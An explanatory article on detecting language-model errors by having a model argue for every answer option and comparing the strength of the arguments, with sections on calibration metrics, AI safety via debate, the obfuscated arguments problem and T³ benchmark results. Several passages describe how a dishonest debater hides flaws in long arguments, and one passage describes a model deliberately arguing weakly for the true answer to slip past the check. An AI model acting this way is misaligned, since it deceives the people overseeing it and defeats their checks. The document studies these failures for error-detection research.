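# Using a language model's justifications for rejected answers to detect its errors

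## What it means to ask a model to defend the answers it rejected

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train these programs on large amounts of text, then train them further to answer questions in conversation. The answers are often right, but the wrong ones tend to read just like the right ones. Researchers therefore look for ways to score each answer so that the scores separate wrong answers from right ones without knowing the correct answer, a task known as *error detection*. One possible way to get such a score is to ask the model to argue for the answers it rejected as well as the one it chose, and then compare the arguments.

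### One question from start to finish

Suppose a model is asked "Who was the third president of the United States?" and given four options: George Washington, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and James Monroe. It picks Monroe, but the right answer is Jefferson. Monroe is the *chosen answer*, the one the model gives before anyone asks it about an alternative. The other three are *rejected answers*. An answer counts as rejected however the model reached its choice, even if the model never considered that answer.

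The user now gives the model four separate prompts, each telling it to write the best case it can for one of the options. Each of the four texts is a *justification*. Because the prompt fixes the answer before the model starts its argument, all four are also *rationalizations*, including the one for Monroe. A *judge*, who may be a person, another model or the same model in a fresh conversation, then reads the texts and gives each a score between 0 and 1, called its *justification strength*. The scores below are made up for illustration.

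| Option | Gist of the justification | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Monroe (chosen) | A Virginian of the founding generation who served two terms | 0.4 |
| Jefferson | Took office in 1801, after Washington's two terms and Adams's single one | 0.9 |
| Adams | Washington's vice-president and a leader of the independence movement | 0.3 |
| Washington | Commanded the army and presided over the constitutional convention | 0.1 |

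The *strength gap* is the strength of the justification for the chosen answer minus that of the strongest justification for a rejected one. Here it is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. The user has set a threshold in advance, say 0.2, and has someone review every answer with a smaller gap, so Monroe goes to review without anyone looking up the list of presidents. If the model had chosen Jefferson, the same four scores would have given a gap of 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5, and the answer would have passed.

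The gap doesn't show how strong the two arguments are. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.75 give a gap of 0.05, and so do 0.3 and 0.25, but the model has good arguments for both answers in the first case and for neither in the second.

Strength scores can come from a judge's ratings or from a logical check, such as whether the justification *entails* the answer, meaning that the answer must be true if the justification is. They can also come from the confidence that the model reports after reading the justifications, which is the method in *Think Twice Before Trusting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In one of that paper's items, about repairing a torn shirt, the model's confidence in its wrong answer fell from 0.7 to 0.45 once it was given justifications for both options.

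### Why the errors are hard to spot

People often hesitate or use clumsy wording when they give a bad answer, but language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Asking them how sure they are helps less than one would hope. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put several sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence in their favoured answers was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Most models were underconfident on easy sets, such as school science questions. Stated confidence was most inflated on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from the American law-school entrance test, where errors were most common.

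Newer models vary a great deal in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen of them on 200 unpublished four-option questions and graded their stated confidence by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Someone who guesses at random and states 25% every time scores 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. The best two scored about 0.103, level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question.

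Outside a benchmark, a person who asks a model a question usually has no answer key to check the response against. People now even give models mathematical conjectures that nobody has settled.

### Three scores that look only at the chosen answer

Comparing justifications has to detect errors better than signals that take less computation. The signal that takes the least is *verbalized confidence*, the probability of being right that a model reports when asked. ConfidenceBench prompts the model for a letter and a number from 0 to 100, where 25 would mean a pure guess. A model that chooses Monroe and reports 85 has a verbalized confidence of 0.85.

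*P(True)* comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), as does the question about the third president and the wrong guess of Monroe. The user shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as its next output, so a model that puts 0.7 on "(A)" and 0.3 on "(B)" has a P(True) of 0.7. Many commercial providers don't reveal these probabilities, but the user can estimate P(True) by asking the same question 30 times and calculating the fraction of "true" replies. If 21 replies are "true", the estimate is 0.7.

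*Self-consistency* estimates confidence without asking the model to state it. The user asks the original question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and calculates the share of responses that match the chosen answer. If the model answers Monroe six times out of ten, Jefferson three times and Adams once, the self-consistency of Monroe is 0.6.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried a method partway to comparing justifications. Before asking for P(True), they showed the model five of its own sampled answers, labelled as brainstormed ideas. This made the model noticeably better at judging any one of them on short-answer tasks, but helped less when the answers were long, as with computer code. The answers were shown without arguments for them, so the experiment did not test what arguments would add. There are reasons to expect that arguments would help with some kinds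 of error and mislead on others.

### Grading the scores

Two measures recur in this field, and they answer different questions.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked right answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as one half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75.

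*Calibration error*, often written ECE for "expected calibration error", is the average distance between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, one groups answers into bands of similar confidence, finds the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages those distances, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 0.9 confidence and gets six right, then gives ten with 0.5 confidence and gets four right. The distances are 0.3 and 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.2.

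A model's confidence scores can be badly calibrated and still help rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, with a probability for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. Because it was overconfident in every probability band, its calibration error equals the full difference, about 0.51, which is very poor. Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or more, and only 5 of the other 70. Nine successes give only a rough estimate, but the probabilities would still help a mathematician decide where to spend computing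 time.

A model can also be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, say 0.8, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to argue for reporting both measures.

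AUROC matters more than calibration error for error detection, and it suits the strength gap better. The gap runs from −1 to 1 and is not a probability, so measuring its calibration error requires converting it to one first.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as a suggestion from the user. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked. They measured confidence in answers, not ratings of arguments, but a model that rates its own justifications in the same conversation might well raise its rating for the chosen answer in a similar way. If the increase were the same on every question, the AUROC would be unchanged, because every gap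 between the ratings for the chosen and rejected answers would shift by the same amount. But the increase would push many wrong answers above a fixed threshold, which is a good reason to score the justifications in a fresh conversation or to set the threshold using questions with known answers.

### Fact and foil

Philosophers were studying how to compare an outcome with its alternatives long before language models existed. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) defends the view that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. But an event has a great many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person asking. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that contrast narrows down which causes are relevant. As Lipton writes in *Making a Difference*, a drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other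 years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why India has a famine when other countries do not. What happened is called the *fact*, and the alternative is the *foil*. On Lipton's account, a good contrastive explanation cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him too.

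The case for Monroe in the table fails by this standard. Jefferson and Washington were also Virginians of the founding generation who served two terms, so the justification, though entirely true, does not favour Monroe over them.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this work to computer scientists in a review that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One advantage he reports is that naming a foil can shorten an explanation. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", one need only point to the six legs, without discussing wings, eyes and stings. Some philosophers object that not every why-question has a foil, since people sometimes just want to know how a thing came about. Even when there is a foil, people usually leave it unstated in ordinary talk. The experiments in *Why Someone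 Asked "Why"* (2026) suggest that listeners infer it mainly from what the asker would have expected to happen. Multiple-choice questions avoid both difficulties because they list the foils.

Arguing for a rejected answer, or foil, is different from explaining why one rejected it. If asked "Why Monroe rather than Jefferson?", the model might reply that Jefferson was the second president. This gives a reason for choosing Monroe, but the reason may be false, as it is here (Jefferson was the third president), and it may have played no part in the model's choice. If the model is instead told to make the best case for Jefferson, it argues as though Jefferson were the answer and doesn't explain its choice. Its claims are then only about presidents, so a judge can check them without any theory of what went on inside the model.

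Miller makes a related distinction between an explanation of how somebody reached a decision and a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is good and need not describe how it was reached. A rejected answer can only have a justification, because the model never chose it.

Models' explanations of their rejections are also unreliable, even about basic facts. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models short profiles of several candidates and asked which one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific replies, the profile contained what the model had called missing.

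### Flagging, replacing and advising

The strength gap for Monroe was −0.5. The most modest response is to flag the answer, which leaves it as it stands but changes what happens next. As next steps, ffrench-Constant and colleagues mention passing the question to a stronger model, declining to answer, asking a person to check, or using more computation.

A bolder step is to replace Monroe with Jefferson, the option with the strongest justification. This is much harder, because the scores must identify the right answer as well as flag a likely error. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, and a threshold flags 20 answers, 12 of them wrong and 8 right. The flag is useful to a careful reviewer, who can read only those 20 answers and bring the total to 92. If the user instead switches all 20 to the best-argued alternative, the 8 right answers become wrong, and the 12 wrong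 ones improve only where that alternative is correct. If it is correct in half of those 12 cases, the total falls from 80 to 78.

Some methods improve accuracy by replacing a model's answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions per question and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Li and colleagues, whose scores come from justifications, say that moving from detecting errors to correcting them is still a challenge.

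The last possibility is to show the justifications to a person and let them decide. This helps only if the person is right more often as a result. A score with a high AUROC does not guarantee that, since the person reads the arguments and may never see the score. Miller points out that an explainer and a listener can want different things. An explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing but less likely explanation than with the true cause. A reader who knows little American history and sees the cases for Monroe and Jefferson side by side may choose the better-written one. The only way to find out whether the justifications help is to compare how often people answer correctly with and without them.

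## Why argument strength might reveal an error, and when it would not

In the Monroe example, the wrong answer got a weak justification and the right answer a strong one. Real scores will tend to fall that way only if four claims hold, at least roughly:

1. True answers have more true support than false ones.
2. The model has access to some of that support, even on questions it gets wrong.
3. An instruction to argue for a given answer brings out knowledge that the model did not use when it answered.
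4. The judge rewards the support in a justification and not its style.

If all four assumptions hold, then when the model chooses a wrong answer, its argument for that answer lacks support that its argument for the right answer has, so the strength gap is low or negative. The assumptions needn't hold on every question, because error detection only requires that wrong answers tend to have lower gaps than right ones. But all four are open to objections, some of them serious.

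### Support that exists and support a model can state

The claim about true answers is almost self-evident. True statements never contradict one another, so someone arguing for Jefferson can freely cite his inauguration in 1801 and who came before and after him, while someone arguing for Monroe has to leave the dates out or get them wrong.

But a correct answer can be hard to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, imagine a model that must convince a judge which word most likely comes next in an unfinished document. The model may favour the right word because of many small statistical patterns it can't explain, and find another word easier to defend. They worry that training models to win debates would reward the more defensible answer over the more accurate one, and they expect this problem wherever pattern recognition outperforms explicit reasoning. The strength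 gap would also mislead in such cases, because it would be negative even though the model's answer was right.

The support for an answer about a date, a quantity or who did what usually fits in a paragraph. A user can test whether the method works for a subject by trying it on questions with known answers, and drop it if the right answers don't get stronger arguments than the wrong ones.

The model may have that support even when it answers wrongly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated facts that a model lacks from facts that it holds but fails to produce. It used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it after seeing the passage that leads up to it. A fact counted as known only if the model also answered ordinary questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded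 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning first, failed to recall 26–34%. Many of their errors therefore concerned facts that the right prompt could bring out.

Wikipedia is a favourable test of what models know, because developers are likely to prioritise it in training, and Calderon and colleagues warn that results may differ on other material. Small models also encode far fewer facts. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85%, compared with 23% for the largest. So the claim about access seems safe for strong models on well-documented subjects, but doubtful for small models or obscure subjects.

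### What an instruction to argue can bring out

One of Calderon and colleagues' questions is which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model may recall the club when given the band, yet fail to recall the band when given the club. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it answered 82.9% of questions that followed the order of the original text, but only 74% of reversed questions. When the questions were multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the thirteen models tested.

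This result gives a concrete reason to expect that justifications could help reveal errors. An instruction to argue for Oasis puts the band's name in the prompt, and the model can then work from the band to the club, which is the easier direction. The benefit is smaller in a multiple-choice test, because the right answer is already in the prompt when the model chooses, so the model has much of this help before anyone asks for a justification. Open questions leave more to gain, but someone first has to think of Oasis as a candidate.

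Writing down related facts can also help a model recall an answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) collected the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while reasoning about simple factual questions. They removed any statement that gave the answer away, then put the remaining facts in a prompt with the model's reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless filler of similar length. For instance, it could name the tenth king of Nepal only after seeing the earlier kings listed.

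However, accuracy also rose when Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with filler ("Let me think." repeated to the same length), from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The model apparently used the extra text for additional computation, regardless of the words. So if a model revises its confidence after writing four justifications, the arguments themselves may have had little effect. Testing this requires a comparison with filler of equal length.

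The recalled facts may also be false. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right in 41.4% of responses whose intermediate facts were all correct, and in 26.4% of those with at least one invented fact. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more invented facts and more wrong answers, but some of it remained in comparisons between responses to the same question.

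A further reason for caution is that the model in these experiments was free to settle on any answer, whereas a justification has its conclusion fixed from the start. A model told to argue for Monroe may recall only what favours Monroe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) cites studies of a related weakness in people, who tended to overestimate how likely a possible event was when they could think of an explanation for it. Because the model argues for every option, any resulting inflation in argument strength should largely cancel when one strength is subtracted from another, provided the inflation is about equal across options. It would not be equal if the model argues harder for the answer it has already given.

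### Scoring the support and not the style

A judge might try to ignore style by checking whether each argument is logically valid. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) had three models write step-by-step explanations for both options of two-option questions. They then used a logic program to test whether the premise and explanation together entailed the conclusion. This test alone picked the right option 51–55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper calls the models "strong rationalizers", able to build a valid argument for either option.

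The result is not very surprising, because a valid argument can reach any conclusion from suitable premises. Judging an argument therefore depends on checking whether its premises are true. Gekhman and colleagues had the same model check each fact separately, this time with web search. Keeping only the responses whose facts passed would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the harder set of questions and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the easier one. A judge without web search has to rely on its own knowledge, which has the same gaps if the judge is the model that wrote the argument.

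### Inference to the best explanation

Philosophers have long debated a similar step from the quality of an explanation to its truth. *Inference to the best explanation* is the principle that one may infer the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you know that Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a row, and then hear that someone saw them jogging together. You conclude that they made up, because that best explains the jogging. The conclusion doesn't follow logically, since they might be business partners with money to discuss.

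Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguishes two senses of "best". The *likeliest* explanation is the one most probably correct, and the *loveliest* is the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely correct but explains almost nothing. Lipton argues that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, judging hypotheses more probable when they are simple, precise and wide in scope. A judge who rates justifications similarly assumes that the answer with the more satisfying justification is more probably true. This assumption can fail when a model has been trained to write satisfying text, because it can then write a lovely justification for a false answer.

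The best-known objection to the principle, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be "the best of a bad lot", because the true one may not be among the candidates. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, answers that this refutes only poorly formulated versions of the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two repairs. One is to require that the best explanation also be good enough in its own right. The other is to conclude only that it is closer to the truth than its rivals.

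Both repairs also apply to justifications. A multiple-choice question normally includes the right answer among its options, but for an open question the candidates are whatever the model or user came up with. If all of them are wrong, the gap can only rank wrong answers. Adding "none of these" ensures that one option is right, but it helps little because such a vague answer gives its defender almost nothing to argue. The gap by itself supports only the conclusion that one answer has a better case than another. That may be enough to flag an answer for review, but replacing it calls for the stricter rule, which requires the rival's case to be strong in itself as well as stronger than the original answer's.

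### Whether lies are harder to defend

Research on supervising AI systems also draws on the hope that truth has an advantage in argument. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue over a question before a human judge, with one agent winning exactly when the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

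Their own experiment used images. Two programs, the debaters, had access to a handwritten digit, and a third, the judge, received only the six pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one it had named in advance. With six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the pixels, it sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, whereas a language model can invent facts when it writes prose.

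Separate justifications also lack the rebuttals that a debate includes. In one published example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who read only the two opening cases would never learn about the passport, and the strength gap compares only opening cases. Even with replies, the truth is not guaranteed to win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

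### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a deeper problem that arose when people debated physics questions under rules based on the 2018 proposal. A dishonest debater could often build an argument so long that neither side could locate its fatal error, though both knew it had one. Barnes and Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

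They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know to be composite but have not publicly factored. In a slightly tightened version of their example, a liar who says the number is prime picks some value X, then claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none from X up to the number's square root. One of these two claims must be false. If an honest opponent could always tell which, they could factor the number.

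Their recipe for such arguments starts with an answer that the debater has to defend, true or not. The debater looks for a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats the process many times. By the end, a debater with a false answer has many plausible false claims to build on. This is careful rationalization, which is also what a model is asked to do when it is told to justify a rejected answer.

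Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so a judge can't reject an argument just because it is long. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being sound. Barnes and Christiano also think experts are justified in being 90% sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. The problem is minor for a paragraph about the third president but serious for a long proof or an engineering plan.

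Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing who has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns each one a probability. Alice must then pick one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA example, Bob could give each subclaim a probability of about one half, and Alice could not show that either probability was wrong without knowing where the factors lie.

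They prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using computation comparable to hers. An honest Alice can always win if she has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Their protocol rejects correct arguments that aren't stable because it can't distinguish them from false ones. They have since corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

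The proof concerns two players with opposed incentives, so it gives no guarantee for a single model that writes separate justifications. It does suggest that the judge should mark down any argument that would fail if one of its many uncertain steps were slightly less likely than stated. But some true answers can only be supported by arguments of this kind, so the judge would mark those down too.

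### Four kinds of error

The strength gap should depend on why the model got the answer wrong. The scores below are invented, and the last column uses the earlier threshold of 0.2.

| Kind of error | Case for the chosen answer | Best case for a rejected answer | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Flagged |
| Slip | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | Flagged |
| Misconception | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 | Passes |
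| Knowing falsehood, with honest justifications | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | Flagged |
| Knowing falsehood, with a weak case for the truth | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 | Passes |

In a case of *ignorance*, the model lacks the relevant fact, so its justifications for every option are equally weak. The gap in strength is near zero whether or not the model guessed correctly. The check then separates questions where the model has the relevant fact from questions where it doesn't, which is useful, but it can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. This assumes that a model without the fact writes weak justifications. A model that invents plausible facts may produce a large gap in either direction.

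A *slip* is an error on a question where the model has the knowledge to do better. The method is best suited to errors of this kind. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) found that they are common across models and datasets.

With a *misconception*, what the model has learned, whether true or false, supports the wrong answer. The model produces strong arguments for that answer and weak ones for the correct answer, so the check accepts the error by a wide margin. Debate can miss errors for the same reason. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that a debater sincerely convinced of a wrong answer could argue for it as well as an opponent argues for the right one.

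Some errors are hard to classify this way. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. A confidence score would miss such an error. The strength gap might catch it if the justifications draw on the correct knowledge, but not if they draw on whatever made the model certain.

A *knowing falsehood* is a wrong answer from a model that has the right answer available but gives another. In this case, the gap depends on the model's cooperation as well as its knowledge. If the model argues honestly for each option when told to, the gap looks like that of a slip, but if it deliberately argues poorly for the right answer, the gap looks like that of a misconception.

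### How much fluency the signal can bear

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose that the strength of a justification is a sum:

strength = support from truth + fluency + noise

Each justification's score is the sum of support from truth, fluency and noise. Support from truth comes from true and relevant facts, fluency is what the model can add whatever the facts are, and noise is chance variation in the writing and judging. The gap is the difference between the two scores, so any fluency the justifications share cancels out.

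Now suppose that the gaps for right answers follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that the gaps for wrong answers follow another, and that both have the same standard deviation σ. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. The difference between their gaps is also normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its standard deviation is √2·σ, because the variances add. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

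AUROC = Φ((mean gap when right − mean gap when wrong) / (√2·σ))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

In an invented example, the gap averages 0.30 when the model's answer is right and 0.10 when it is wrong, with σ at 0.20. The difference in means divided by √2σ is 0.20/0.283, or about 0.71, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76. With two options, these means could arise if the model's chosen answer always got a bonus of 0.20, and the truth added 0.10 to the gap when that answer was right and subtracted 0.10 when it was wrong. The bonus doesn't affect the AUROC because it raises both means equally.

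A more fluent model is harder to check only if its fluency strengthens the cases for false answers more than the cases for true ones. If the model learns to write better cases for its wrong answers, so that their mean gap rises from 0.10 to 0.28, the AUROC falls to about 0.53, barely better than guessing. Fluency may well help false cases more, because a true case that already scores 0.9 has little room to rise.

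Even the better of these two signals produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the user flags every gap below 0.20. If the mean gap is 0.30 for right answers and 0.10 for wrong ones, the check flags about 69 of the wrong answers and 278 of the 900 right ones, so only about one flag in five marks a real error. Lowering the threshold to zero flags about 31 wrong answers and 60 right ones. About a third of those flags mark real errors, but the check misses more than two-thirds of the errors. The signal does better when errors are more common. If 300 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, nearly half the flags at the 0.20 threshold would mark real errors.

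A single mean for wrong answers also hides differences between kinds of error. Suppose half the errors are slips with a mean gap of −0.10, and half are misconceptions with a mean gap of 0.30, the same as for right answers. The mean gap across all errors is still 0.10, but the AUROC is 0.92 for slips and 0.5 for misconceptions, which averages to 0.71.

That mixture changes when a model reasons before it answers. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but could not recall directly. If reasoning removed 60% of the slips and none of the misconceptions, the model would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones would be harder to detect with this method. 100 errors would become 70, 50 of them misconceptions, and the AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.62. At the 0.20 threshold, the check would catch about half of the errors,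 down from 62%.

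## Benchmark tests in which the model justifies every option

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of the idea so far. They had each model justify every option of a multiple-choice question, then used the justifications to score the answer it had already chosen. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Zhipu AI's GLM-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0. All three are long out of date, so the results are partly of historical interest, but later work has mostly tested related methods rather than this one.

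Before using any justifications, Li and colleagues checked that a rival answer can expose an error. They used film reviews and sentence pairs that people had edited just enough to change the correct label. If GPT-3.5 labels both the original review and the edited one positive, at least one of those labels must be wrong. Suppose it gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.8 for the edited version. If the original is positive, the edited review must be negative, and the second reply leaves a probability of 0.2 for that. Averaging 0.9 and 0.2 lowers the original answer's score to 0.55. This adjustment raised the AUROC, but it depends on people writing edited questions, and they wanted something that the model could produce by itself.

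### From justifications to a score

The method, called T³, has two steps. First, the model gets a separate prompt for each option, containing the question, that option and an instruction to justify it as the answer. Then the model gets a prompt containing the question, all the options and all the justifications, labelled "Possible explanation 1", "Possible explanation 2" and so on, and is told to give its best guesses and the probability that each is correct. The model answers this second prompt twice, once with the justifications in their original order and once in reverse. The score is the average of the two probabilities it gives the chosen answer. A five-option question takes seven calls to the model, five for the justifications and two for the probabilities.

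In the example of the torn shirt, the model had chosen to sew the tear directly, while the right answer was to turn the shirt inside out first. The model gave its choice 0.6 when the case for it came first and 0.3 when the case for the rival came first, which averaged to the final score of 0.45. Li and colleagues' other published example is about removing dog hair from a couch. The model had chosen a damp sponge, but the answer key listed a dry one. The model gave the damp sponge 0.7 when the case for it came first and 0.3 when it came second, so the score fell from an initial 0.7 to 0.5.

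In both examples the model chose whichever argument came first. The sponge's lower score therefore comes from a preference so weak that the order of the arguments could reverse it, not from a better argument for the dry sponge. A preference that weak may still be a useful sign of error.

T³ measures the model's confidence after it has read the justifications for every option. No step scores the justifications, so T³ doesn't directly measure how much stronger one is than another. On two-option questions where the probabilities sum to one, ranking answers by the chosen option's probability p gives the same order as ranking them by the difference between the two probabilities, 2p − 1. But this is still a difference in confidence, judged by the same model that wrote the justifications.

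Asking about all the options in one prompt has the advantage of making them compete for probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead had models state their confidence in each of four options separately. The four figures should add up to 100%, but when the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how they asked. When the prompt presented each option as the user's answer, the average total was still 135% to 243%. Dividing each separate confidence by the total can also correct for this, but that method belongs with the comparison of rival answers and repeated sampling.

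### Six datasets, 300 questions each

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 300 questions from each of six datasets. On IMDB and Flipkart, the model judged whether a film or product review was positive or negative. On SNLI, it judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and on HANS, only whether it followed. On CommonsenseQA, it answered everyday questions with five options, and on PIQA, it chose the right one of two ways to do a practical task.

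The most informative baseline is T³'s final prompt without the justifications, which asks only for guesses and probabilities. Another baseline, the *prompt ensemble*, averages the probabilities from five versions of that prompt with different layouts and option orders. *Sampled reasoning* is self-consistency with 30 step-by-step solutions. The *hybrid* method combines the stated probability with agreement between samples.

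| Dataset | GPT-3.5's accuracy | AUROC, probabilities only | AUROC, best rival method | AUROC, T³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95% | 0.828 | 0.877 (prompt ensemble) | 0.879 |
| Flipkart | 85% | 0.793 | 0.795 (hybrid) | 0.813 |
| SNLI | 62% | 0.636 | 0.690 (prompt ensemble) | 0.779 |
| HANS | 62% | 0.533 | 0.719 (prompt ensemble) | 0.699 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71% | 0.694 | 0.818 (sampled reasoning) | 0.835 |
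| PIQA | 86% | 0.768 | 0.879 (prompt ensemble) | 0.834 |

T³ beats the bare request for probabilities on all six datasets, by 0.098 on average. Compared with the best other method on each dataset, it scores higher on four and lower on two. With 300 questions, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.03, and GPT-3.5 got only about 15 of the IMDB questions wrong, so of these margins only the one on SNLI, 0.089, is comfortably larger than the noise.

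Much of the advantage over the bare request may also come from averaging, since T³ averages over two prompts and the bare request uses only one. The prompt ensemble also averages over prompts but uses no justifications. Its mean AUROC over the six datasets is 0.786, compared with 0.807 for T³ and 0.709 for the bare request. T³'s average advantage is therefore about 0.10 over the bare request but only about 0.02 over the prompt ensemble. Combining T³ with the prompt ensemble gave mixed results. The combination reached 0.903 on PIQA and 0.745 on HANS, better than either method alone, but fell to 0.742 on Flipkart and 0.708 on SNLI.

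Li and colleagues also report results for a fixed threshold of 0.5. On CommonsenseQA, 81% of the answers that scored above it were right, and 92% of the right answers scored above it. For 300 questions, the check would flag about 58 answers, of which about 41 would be wrong and 17 right, and it would pass about 46 wrong answers. Most of the flags would be worth a reviewer's time, but more than half of the errors would not be flagged.

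### Taking the method apart

Li and colleagues changed one part of T³ at a time to find out which parts matter. For comparison, the last row repeats the bare request.

| Version | IMDB | Flipkart | SNLI | HANS | CommonsenseQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T³ | 0.879 | 0.813 | 0.779 | 0.699 | 0.839 | 0.834 |
| Ordinary reasoning instead of per-option justifications | 0.724 | 0.766 | 0.671 | 0.537 | 0.787 | 0.813 |
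| One justification per prompt, scores averaged | 0.865 | 0.795 | 0.685 | 0.541 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| Justifications in one order only | 0.759 | 0.717 | 0.706 | 0.607 | 0.803 | 0.804 |
| No justifications | 0.828 | 0.793 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.694 | 0.768 |

(The score for T³ on CommonsenseQA is 0.835 in the main results and 0.839 here.)

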